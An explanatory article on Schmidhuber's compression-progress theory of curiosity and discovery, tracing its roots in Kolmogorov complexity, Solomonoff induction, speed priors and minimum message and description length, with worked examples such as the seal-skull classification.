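# Curiosity and compression as a theory of scientific discovery: Schmidhuber, Solomonoff and minimum description length

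## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Compression progress is the central idea of a theory of curiosity and scientific discovery that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed between 1990 and 2010. In this theory, science is a kind of data compression, which shrinks a computer file so that a program can restore the original exactly. A scientist who finds a pattern in a set of observations can then record them in less space.

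Schmidhuber makes two claims, and a reader could accept either without the other. The first is that explaining observations means describing them briefly. A regularity, meaning any pattern that permits a shorter description, lets a scientist replace a long table of measurements with a rule and some small corrections. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, equates the shortened version of the data with their explanation. The second claim, about discovery, is that scientists choose experiments to find observations that seem irregular now but will become shorter to describe once they have learned something. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in description length.

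His main example is Newton's law of gravity, which a programmer can write as a short piece of code. Suppose a camera records the height of a falling apple at 100 moments, each as a 10-bit number. (A bit is a single 0 or 1, and ten of them can distinguish 1,024 heights.) The raw record takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the law can instead write down the law, the starting height, the moment of release, and the small gap between the calculated and measured heights at each of the 100 moments. If 2 bits are enough for each gap, the gaps take 200 bits, and this version is shorter than the raw record as long as the law and the starting values take fewer than 800 bits. The law has to be written down only once, so the difference in length grows with every apple recorded.

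General relativity then shortened the description further, because it covers many deviations from Newton's predictions that a Newtonian has to list one by one. The best-known case is the orbit of Mercury, whose long axis rotates slightly faster than Newton's law implies. Einstein's equations account for the extra rotation, so it no longer has to be recorded separately. Compression is a matter of degree, so an incomplete law can still explain a good deal. As Schmidhuber notes, Newton's law leaves the quantum fluctuations of the apple's atoms unexplained, but it still shortens the record of the fall.

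Schmidhuber thinks a scientist of this sort should pursue improvements in compression, rather than data that already compress well. A scientist who only wanted compressible data would do best to sit in a dark room, where the visual record is an unbroken run of black and takes almost no space. A screen of white noise is incompressible, since no rule will ever shorten a record of it. Schmidhuber counts both as boring because neither record will get any shorter than it already is.

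### Why a good predictor is a compressor

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a horse race to introduce the link between prediction and message length. Eight horses race many times, and someone has to report each winner over a wire in 0s and 1s. Three bits per race are enough to distinguish eight horses. But the horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each, so the reporter can use shorter codewords for likelier winners: 0 for the favourite, 10 for the next horse, 110 and 1110 for the two after that, and six bits for each of the last four. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. This code uses an average of 2 bits per race instead of 3.

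In this code a horse with probability p gets a word of −log₂ p bits, so a horse with a 1/2 chance gets 1 bit and one with a 1/64 chance gets 6 bits. No code of this type has a shorter average length. A word of length l rules out every longer word that begins with it, which uses up a share 2^(−l) of all the possible words. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, and minimising the average length under that limit gives each outcome a length of −log₂ p.

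An event with a predicted probability of 99 percent should ideally take about 0.015 bits to encode, but no single codeword is that short. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding a whole sequence as one number between 0 and 1. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes how the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, and repeats the process on that part. Three events with predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 leave an interval of width 0.405, which corresponds to about 1.3 bits. Over a long sequence the rounding hardly matters, and the total is approximately the sum of −log₂ p over all the symbols, the formula that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives for language models. The receiver recovers the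 symbols by running an identical copy of the predictor and dividing the intervals in the same way.

Any predictor can be used as a compressor, and better predictions mean fewer bits. This holds even for a predictor that names one outcome and gives no probabilities. Schmidhuber observes that in that case it is enough to store the predictor, the cases it got wrong and when they happened. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports that large language models trained mainly on text, combined with arithmetic coding, compressed other kinds of data better than the standard compressors designed for those kinds. The comparison left out the size of the models, which is a serious omission for a theory of explanation, because a receiver who lacks the model cannot recover the data. The description length of some data is the number of bits it takes to write them down so that a reader can recover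 them exactly, so it has to include the bits for any model used. Otherwise a "law" could contain the whole table of measurements and appear to compress it to nothing.

### The shortest program

Measuring description length also requires a fixed language. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who founded this branch of the subject, ran into this problem in the 1950s when he asked how few bits could hold a given body of data. He later recalled, in an account quoted by Grace Solomonoff (2026) in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, that one could pack any string into a single bit "using a suitable definition". For example, two people could agree that 1 stands for the complete works of Shakespeare, but their agreement would explain nothing about the works.

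The way out is to let descriptions be computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine with a tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules, and he argued that it could carry out any calculation that a person can do by a fixed procedure. Some of these machines are universal: given the rule list of any other machine as input, a universal machine imitates it. Ordinary programming languages have the same power, provided the computer has unlimited memory. Once somebody fixes a universal computer U, every string of bits x has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

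K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Choosing a different computer changes K(x) by only a limited amount. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain this with two programming languages. Suppose the shortest Java program for x is 50,000 bits long. A LISP programmer can put a Java compiler written in LISP in front of that program. If the compiler is c bits long, the LISP complexity of x is at most 50,000 + c, and c is the same for every x. Likewise, a LISP compiler written in Java limits how much the Java complexity can exceed the LISP complexity.

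This is more reassuring for large data sets than for small ones. A constant of 10,000 bits is one percent of a million-bit record but ten times the length of a 1,000-bit one. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that it markedly affects short strings. Grünwald and Vitányi themselves regard a statement about the exact complexity of one particular string as not very meaningful. For a theory of science, this means that a large saving on a large body of data is fairly objective, while a saving of a few dozen bits may result from the choice of language.

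A worse obstacle is that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, a programmer could build a second program around it that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least m. The second program would consist of a fixed part, say 5,000 bits, plus the number m, which takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits to write. If m is one million, the second program is about 5,040 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. The argument descends from an old paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in fewer than twenty words.

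Brute force cannot compute K(x) either. We could run every program shorter than x to see which ones print it, but some programs run forever, and Turing showed that no general procedure can identify them all. We can still approximate K(x) from above. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and a longer search may lower that limit, but in general nobody can tell whether it is close to the true value.

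Schmidhuber writes that if the history of the universe is computable, its simplest explanation would be the shortest program that computes it, but there is no general way to find that program. In his account, physicists therefore take a small part of the world at a time and look for a law that compresses their observations better than their previous best law. The size of a discovery is how much it improves on the previous best description, which scientists already have, so they don't need to know how far they still are from the shortest one.

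### Three strings of 1,000 bits

A string's shortest program can be much shorter than the encoding a statistical coder produces. The table compares three 1,000-bit strings: one that alternates between 0 and 1 (010101...), a record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the first 1,000 binary digits of pi. It gives the approximate number of bits each string takes under two simple statistical coders and as a shortest program. "Fixed" stands for instructions whose length does not grow with the string.

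| String | Coder that counts 0s and 1s | Coder that also looks one bit back | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1,000 | 19 | fixed + 9 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | almost certainly 990 or more |
| Digits of pi | 1,000 | 1,000 | fixed + 10 |

A coder that only counts finds as many 0s as 1s in the alternating string and cannot shorten it. A coder that also looks at the previous bit can soon predict the next one, because 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1. If it starts from even odds and updates them after every bit by Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating a probability from a count, it encodes the whole string in about 19 bits. A program can instead print "01" 500 times, and the number 500 takes about 9 bits to write.

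The coin tosses can't be compressed, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, but 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a program. A fair coin therefore nearly always produces an incompressible string.

Pi behaves like the coin under both statistical coders. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber states that every finite sequence of digits occurs in pi as often as it would in a truly random expansion, so no simple statistical learner will predict the next digit better than guessing. He presents this as fact, but the property, called normality, was a conjecture when he wrote, and *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe* (2021) explicitly treats it as an assumption. The contrast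 between statistical coding and program length does not depend on normality. Pi equals 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and a program built on a formula of this kind needs only the number of digits to print as input, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 digits.

At 1,000 bits the fixed part may cancel the gain, since a program of 125 characters at 8 bits each is already as long as the string, but at a million digits the gain is clear. Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of running time. The series above would need something like 2^1000 terms to settle 1,000 binary digits. Much faster formulas exist, but their speed does not affect the measure. Real observers have limited time and methods. An observer who can only count digits can compress pi no better than white noise, so Schmidhuber defines what is novel or interesting relative to a particular observer and what that observer can learn.

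### Reward for learning

To turn this into a theory of what scientists do, Schmidhuber borrows from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. At each step, an agent observes something, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts how the agent chooses actions to raise its expected total future reward. This is difficult largely because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, for instance a positive number for reaching a goal and a negative one for hitting a wall. An intrinsic reward is one the agent generates itself from changes in its own knowledge. Schmidhuber's agents have a compressor, which predicts or encodes the history so far and improves with practice, and a controller, which chooses the actions and receives intrinsic reward in proportion to the bits saved by the compressor's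 improvement. Schmidhuber gives the example of a room full of boxes, where every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. Only the red boxes bring learning and therefore reward, so the controller just has to acquire the habit of opening the next unopened red box.

### The lineage

In a technical report of February 1960, Solomonoff proposed that short descriptions should have high probability. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) developed this idea into prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of the programs that produce a sequence. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 arrived at program length independently, through the study of information and randomness. Chris Wallace and David Boulton in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen in 1978, brought description length into practical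 statistics with the methods now called minimum message length and minimum description length. These methods choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of model and data. Schmidhuber came to the subject through work on agents that act. His 1990 agents earned intrinsic reward for prediction errors, his 1991 agents for improving their predictions, and his 1995 agents for the distance between their probabilities before and after an observation. In a system he developed from 1997 to 2002, two learners bet against each other on the results of experiments. His 2007 and 2008 papers restated the principle in terms of saved bits, and his 2010 overview combined the twenty years of work into one theory.

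## Solomonoff induction: predicting by weighing every program

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that uses every computer program able to reproduce the observations so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The shortest program for some data shows how far they can be compressed, but it makes only one forecast and doesn't show how likely the alternatives are. Ray Solomonoff wanted a probability for each possible next observation.

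Solomonoff began by treating all induction as the single problem of extending a very long sequence of symbols, which presumably contains all the information the forecaster will use. In his 1964 paper, he suggests that almost every problem of induction fits this form. For example, tomorrow's weather is the next entry in a weather record, and the result of a new experiment is the next entry in a record of earlier results. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to define by logic alone how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, describes Solomonoff's project as a continuation of Carnap's, with computing machines in place of logical languages. The 1964 paper offered four models of induction but few rigorous results about them. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory mathematically rigorous around 1970.

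### Three rules and eight bits

A forecaster with only three rules shows how the method works. As programs, "all zeros" takes 2 bits, "fair coin" takes 3, and "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" takes 4. Each rule starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. After each new bit, the forecaster multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave that bit. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The forecast is the weighted average of the three rules' forecasts.

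| Bits seen | Share of "all zeros" | Share of "fair coin" | Share of "alternate" | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| 01010101 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

The first 1 eliminates "all zeros", which gave it zero probability. "Fair coin" is consistent with any string, but its weight halves with every bit. After 01010101 that weight is 1/8 × 1/256, or 1/2,048, while the alternating rule still has its original 1/16. The alternating rule therefore has 128/129 of the total weight, about 0.992. The probability that the next bit is 0 is that share plus half of the coin's, about 0.996. If the next bit were 1 instead, the alternating rule would be eliminated, and "fair coin", the only entry left on the list, would have all the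 weight.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff's list contains every program. It needs a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has already printed. The universal prior of a string x is then

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal here if no shorter initial part of it prints x. It may keep printing after x, and what it prints next is its forecast. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 is the string x followed by a 0. This is the same calculation as in the table, but over an infinite list of programs.

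Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the weights in two ways. In the first, the computer's input comes from flipping a fair coin for each bit. A given 3-bit program then begins the input with probability 1/8, and M(x) is the probability that random input produces output beginning with x. The second gives equal weight to all programs of some large fixed length. If that length were 10 bits, for example, 128 of the 1,024 possible strings would begin with a given 3-bit program, and the remaining 7 bits would be padding that changes nothing. That program therefore gets 128/1,024, or 1/8, of the total weight. Short programs receive more weight because they can be padded in more ways.

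Each program is deterministic, but the sum over all programs also covers probabilistic rules. For example, a 3-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output can represent a fair coin. Printing a particular 8-bit string this way takes 3 + 8 = 11 bits of input, which gives a weight of 2^(−11), or 1/2,048, the same as before. A program with an arithmetic decoder can do the same for any computable distribution by turning random input bits into data with the right frequencies.

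The sum also includes every surviving program, whereas minimum message length and minimum description length select a single model. Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another bit. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards either continuation, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff corrected this technical flaw by rescaling the probabilities.

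### How many errors it can make

If the data follow a deterministic law, the length of a program that prints them limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a program of 100 bits prints the whole sequence, and a forecaster always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, since the programs that printed the wrong bit drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−100), the weight of the correct program, so it can halve at most 100 times. The forecaster therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

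Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 extends this to data with chance in them. It assumes a computable source, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of any string. Let K be the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true one, and square it. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, states a bound on the expected total of these squares, which for binary data and a source of weight 2^(−K) comes to

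total expected squared error ≤ K × (ln 2) / 2, or about 0.35 K

The proof has three steps. The true source is on the list with weight 2^(−K), so M(x) is always at least 2^(−K) times the true probability of x. A code built from M therefore uses at most K bits more on any string than a code built from the true probabilities. For a single binary prediction, the squared difference between M's probability and the true one is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected number of extra bits, and summing this inequality over all predictions gives the bound. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large because they count the error on both symbols.

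For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected sum of the squared forecast errors is at most about 35. Each forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such misses over the whole future is below 3,500.

The theorem does not require several assumptions that scientists usually make. The observations need not be independent, the law need not be deterministic, and nobody has to guess the right family of laws beforehand. The law may even change at some date, as long as K includes the bits needed to specify the change and the date. But the theorem limits only the total error, not when the errors occur, and a scientist who does not know K cannot tell whether the last large error has already happened.

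Past data can make a much tighter bound on future errors possible. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. The original bound allows for something like a million errors, but very little remains to learn after the image has appeared once in full. The tighter bound uses the length of the shortest program for the source given the past data as input, which is short here because the program only has to copy the image.

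They also show how M handles a problem in older methods. Suppose someone assumes that every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After any number of black ravens, the hypothesis that all ravens are black still has probability zero, because it is a single point among infinitely many. Under M the hypothesis starts with a positive weight, since a short program prints 1 forever, and evidence can raise its probability. Strangely, M also assigns a higher probability to a 0 after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "a million ones, then a 0" has a shorter program, though both probabilities are tiny.

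### Why no program can compute the predictions

As with Kolmogorov complexity, a computer can only approximate M(x). It runs all programs in turn, a few steps each, and adds a program's weight when that program prints x, but nobody can tell in general how much further the total will rise. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals and can move up or down as they grow. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a procedure can produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

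More computing power would not help, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in an argument against Carnap published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its forecast at each step and writing down the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half.

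The predictor from the previous section that only counts 0s and 1s starts with even odds, so the sequence built against it begins with 0. The predictor then gives 0 better odds, so the next bit is 1, which makes the counts equal again. The sequence continues as 010101..., which any predictor that also looks one bit back soon learns. A sequence can be built against that better predictor too, and against every computable improvement on it. M learns all of these sequences, and makes at most as many mistakes on each as the length of the shortest program for it. Solomonoff accepted in 1997 that any device as accurate as his must be incomputable.

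### Charging for running time

One response is to count running time as well as length. Levin's search, published in 1973, runs in phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of length l a budget of 2^(i − l) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 20, when its budget reaches 2^10, or 1,024, steps. A formula in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives a total of about 40 million steps for all phases up to that point. A 30-bit program with the same running time doesn't finish until phase 40, by which time the search has used about 86 trillion steps.

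This search leads to a different measure of complexity, usually written Kt:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) }, over all programs p that print x

In Kt, adding one bit to a program raises the total as much as doubling its running time. For the slow series for pi from the previous section, running time adds about 1,000 to the total for printing 1,000 binary digits, so the series no longer has a lower total than a program that lists them. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because a search can stop once every remaining program would have a higher total than the best one found. Solomonoff used Levin's search in his designs for learning machines but considered the plain version practical only for very small problems. He planned to use the solutions of easy problems to change the probabilities that guide the search, so that it could solve harder ones.

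*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turned the same idea into a prior for prediction, and *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the reasoning behind it. If a deterministic computer with limited resources generates everything we observe, data that take very long to compute should be rare. Schmidhuber postulates that all the strings no method can compute within time t have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t. This is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the source's probabilities be computable and allows its outcomes to be random.

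Filan and colleagues worked out how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length l and running time t a weight of 2^(−2l)/t. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with weight 2^(−l)/t, which penalises length less. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a weight of 2^(−30) under Schmidhuber's prior, 2^(−20) under the variant, and 2^(−10) under M.

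A predictor using either prior learns any deterministic sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Its errors on these sequences grow only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. Filan and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their variant when the source involves chance. They could not prove one for Schmidhuber's prior and suspected that none holds.

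Neither prior is practical. In the worst case, the computing time for Schmidhuber's prior is bounded by an exponential of the string's length, and for the variant by an exponential of an exponential. Filan and colleagues used Putnam's construction to show that no polynomial-time method can closely approximate either one. Such a method could be used to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that it predicts badly, but the prior is guaranteed to learn every polynomial-time sequence. So limiting running time makes prediction computable, but a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence cannot itself run in polynomial time. For sequences that are easy to generate, however, the predictions of Schmidhuber's prior take only polynomial time to compute.

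### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. It is easy to defend as a convenience, since simple hypotheses are easier to use, but Solomonoff's theory seems to support the stronger claim that simplicity leads to the truth. His predictor gives higher probability to the continuation that makes the whole sequence more compressible, and the theorem shows that its forecasts converge on the true probabilities for every computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". They find it especially persuasive that the preference for short programs comes from treating all long programs alike.

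Sterkenburg argued in a 2016 paper that this reasoning is circular. A source is called effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that never decrease. Each universal computer defines a Solomonoff predictor. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that these predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give some weight to every effective source and none to anything else, provided that a computer can approximate the weights in the same way. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of sources converges on the true source if that source is on the list. The bound on its error has the same form as Solomonoff's, with −log₂ of the source's starting weight in place of K. The argument for Occam's razor therefore amounts to saying that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source do well when the source is effective.

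The three-rule forecaster's convergence depends little on its preference for short programs, and a forecaster that prefers longer ones converges as well. If the weights are reversed, "all zeros" starts with 1/16 and the alternating rule with 1/4. When the data are eight zeros, the second bit rules out the alternating rule and the coin's weight falls to 1/2,048 by the eighth. "All zeros" then has 0.992 of the remaining weight, the same share the alternating rule had in the earlier example.

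A defender could correctly answer that this reversal is impossible on an infinite list, because the weights must add up to a finite number, so very long programs can't all have large ones. But the same argument applies to any order in which the hypotheses might be listed, including an arbitrary one, so it shows only that some hypotheses must come late. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that the computer's random input need not come from a fair coin. Other computable sources of randomness produce the same class of predictors, as long as they give no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and a program's weight then no longer depends simply on its length.

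Schmidhuber had already described the connection in similar terms in 2003, when he called Occam's razor "just a natural by-product of a computability assumption". He regards this as a success for the theory. He and Sterkenburg agree that the argument depends on computability, but they disagree about whether that assumption needs further defence. Schmidhuber thinks it is very weak, because without it nobody could specify the environment formally. In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg replies that computability is about what people can calculate, and he sees little reason to impose it on the world. In any case, the theorem gives no independent evidence that nature favours short programs.

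### Computable predictors in place of a computable world

The 2016 paper ends with a more promising suggestion, to apply the restriction to forecasters. Whatever nature does, people can only build predictors that a computer can run. The mixture's total code length exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, −log₂ of the predictor's weight in the mixture, and this bound holds on any sequence, wherever the data come from.

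Rathmanner and Hutter use a result of this kind to answer the worry that the world may not be computable. Even if no program can calculate a coin's bias, the estimates from Laplace's rule approach it. Laplace's rule is a short program, so M predicts almost as well as the rule does. More generally, M succeeds wherever some computable predictor succeeds. This is the best argument for Solomonoff's method because it assumes nothing about the structure of the universe.

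Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter uses Putnam's argument to show the limits of Solomonoff induction. If only computable predictors are possible methods, then a mixture of all of them is not a possible method, because it is not computable. Levin's framework is an attempt to avoid this problem by admitting all effective sources, whose mixture is itself effective. But although the mixture's probabilities for whole strings can be approximated from below, a version of Putnam's construction proves that its predictions for the next bit cannot. Admitting predictors that are even less computable leads to the same problem at the next level. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal.

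### Which computer?

M also depends on the choice of universal computer. Suppose the alternating rule takes 14 bits on another machine, while the coin still takes 3. After 01010101, the alternating rule holds only 1/9 of the weight, and it needs ten more correct bits to raise that share to 0.992. When the main rival is a coin, a rule needs one more observation to reach the same share for each extra bit in its program.

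Choosing a different machine can reverse a forecast. If a machine has a 2-bit program for "alternate for eight bits, then print 1 forever" and the original three rules keep their lengths, the chance of a 0 after 01010101 falls to about 0.20. The next bit would show whether the alternation stops there, but a machine could equally have a short program that alternates for eight million bits before changing.

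Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective choice of computer. In a 2009 remark that Sterkenburg quotes, he recalled thinking that the dependence on this choice was "a serious flaw in the concept". He eventually came to see the choice as a way to express prior knowledge, and in a 2003 report he wrote that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each field of problems. This approach makes the method more usable, but it doesn't provide a single prior for everyone.

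The standard reply is that the choice of computer stops mattering as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest starting the sequence with everything already known, if necessary the whole of science, so that every prediction draws on a long history. This helps if the computer was fixed beforehand and its difference from other reasonable computers is small compared with that history. They overstate this when they say that the predictions become independent of the computer. Sterkenburg points out that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, although the forecasts do converge with probability 1 if a computable source generates the data.

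The philosopher Sven Neth has shown that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to incomputability. In Sterkenburg's summary, a supporter of Solomonoff induction cannot appeal both to computable approximations and to long-run agreement, because two approximations may never agree. Every computable predictor whose probabilities add up properly gives probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, but a different predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. On 010101..., for example, the predictor that only counts 0s and 1s stays near 1/2 forever, while the one that uses the previous bit approaches certainty. Bayesian convergence results don't apply here because they require both predictors to start by giving probability zero to the same events.

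One response is that a scientist's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for estimating them. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a person or machine whose calculations are all computable. Another response is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These might then agree, but they would share an assumption about the world beyond computability, and the universal prior was meant to avoid any such assumption.

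### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff called his probability "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it in that role, arguing that for practical purposes an incomputable ideal is hardly worse than one that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Perfect chess would require searching every possible continuation of the game, which no computer could complete, yet programs that search a small fraction of them beat world champions. Chemists use approximations to quantum electrodynamics because the exact calculations are usually infeasible.

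The comparison with chess holds only in part. Chess has one set of rules, so everyone approximates the same perfect play, but each universal computer has a different Solomonoff predictor. Sterkenburg notes in a 2026 chapter that any computable prediction method approximates one of these predictors if the computer and time limit are chosen suitably. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable method. He thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

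Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression method describes briefly, and they suggested a link with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting as evidence of one particular bias. He thinks that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit that bias, and that calling it an approximation to the universal prior does not answer the question.

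Some approximations work well on a restricted list of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter's main example is context tree weighting, a compression method whose rules predict the next bit from at most the last d bits. The number of such rules grows doubly exponentially with d, yet the method calculates their weighted sum exactly and quickly, giving shorter rules more weight. In the usual version the user chooses d in advance, so the list excludes patterns that depend on bits further back.

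## Minimum message length and minimum description length

Minimum message length (MML) and minimum description length (MDL) are methods of choosing between statistical models by how short a description of the data each allows. Both make Solomonoff's idea practical by having the user pick a family of models, such as polynomials, whose code lengths a computer can calculate, instead of considering every program. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, acknowledges that such a method will miss some regularities. For example, a code built on polynomials can compress the track of a falling stone but not the digits of pi.

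Both methods began with a two-part code, a description that first states a model and then states the data with the model's help. For a hypothesis H and data D, the total length is

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. A more elaborate hypothesis takes more bits to state but leaves smaller errors to record. The method chooses the hypothesis for which L(H) + L(D | H) is smallest.

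### Sorting seal skulls

*An information measure for classification* (Wallace and Boulton, 1968) introduced the two-part message to solve a problem in taxonomy. A biologist has measured many animals and wants to sort them into kinds without knowing how many kinds there are. The programs of the time grouped animals by similarity, but the many measures of similarity produced different groups. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. They took the idea from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and did not cite Solomonoff.

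Their message lists the number of classes, the label for each class, the average and spread of every measurement within each class, the class of each animal, and finally each animal's measurements. Common classes get short labels, and measurements close to the class average get short codewords. A new class is worth adding if its members are so alike that the bits saved on their measurements exceed the bits needed to describe the class.

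This rule also determines the number of classes. If the message contained only the animals' labels and measurements, adding classes would keep shortening it until every animal had its own class. The class descriptions prevent this because each new one lengthens the message. With more animals, the descriptions make up a smaller part of the message, so the method can separate classes that differ only slightly.

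Wallace and Boulton tried the method on about 30 measurements of each of 217 fur seal skulls from six species. Their program had no information about species, sex or place of capture. It found seven classes, which corresponded fairly closely to the male and female groups that had a reasonable number of skulls. One class contained 59 of the 60 males of one subspecies and only two other skulls.

The program recovered much of a zoologist's classification using only message length as its criterion, and its errors were reasonable. It could not separate two species whose average measurements seldom differed by more than about 0.3 standard deviations, but people also found those skulls hard to tell apart. It also grouped seven males of another subspecies with the females, but these were the younger males, whose skulls look more like female ones. However, this was a single small data set, and Wallace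 and Boulton had not yet used their measure to judge classifications produced by other programs.

### Why the shortest message picks a probable theory

An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a length of −log₂ p bits, so L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H). The same relation works in reverse. Any code for hypotheses implicitly gives each one a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)), and adding the two lengths gives

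L(H) + L(D | H) = −log₂ [ P(H) × P(D | H) ]

By Bayes' rule, the product in brackets equals the posterior probability of H (its probability given the data) multiplied by P(D), which is the same for every hypothesis. The hypothesis with the shortest message therefore has the highest posterior probability. Each bit by which one message is shorter than another doubles the odds in favor of its hypothesis. In the three-rule example of the previous section, the message for 01010101 is 7 bits shorter under the alternating rule than under the fair coin, so the alternating rule is 128 times as probable.

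The result depends on the prior, and Wallace and Boulton expected readers to object that nobody can know it. They replied that their own priors were flat over a range taken from the data, and that the important part of the formula was the width of the interval around a parameter's value. Under a smooth prior, each exact value of a parameter such as a length has probability zero, but a message can only state a rounded value, which stands for a small interval with a positive probability.

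Working with intervals also avoids a fault in the common practice of choosing the value with the highest posterior density. That value can change with the choice of variable. For example, describing a set of cubes by their side lengths may give a different answer from describing them by their volumes. The probability of an interval is the same in both descriptions.

### How many digits a parameter deserves

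*Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) quotes the mathematician John Kemeny's warning to scientists, "do not use more precision in your theories than is necessary." Li and Vitanyi ask how to tell what is necessary, and illustrate the difficulty with an urn in which one third of the balls are white. Someone who always adopts the observed fraction cannot get exactly one third after 100 draws, because 100 is not divisible by 3. The last digits of the observed fraction are due to chance in the sample.

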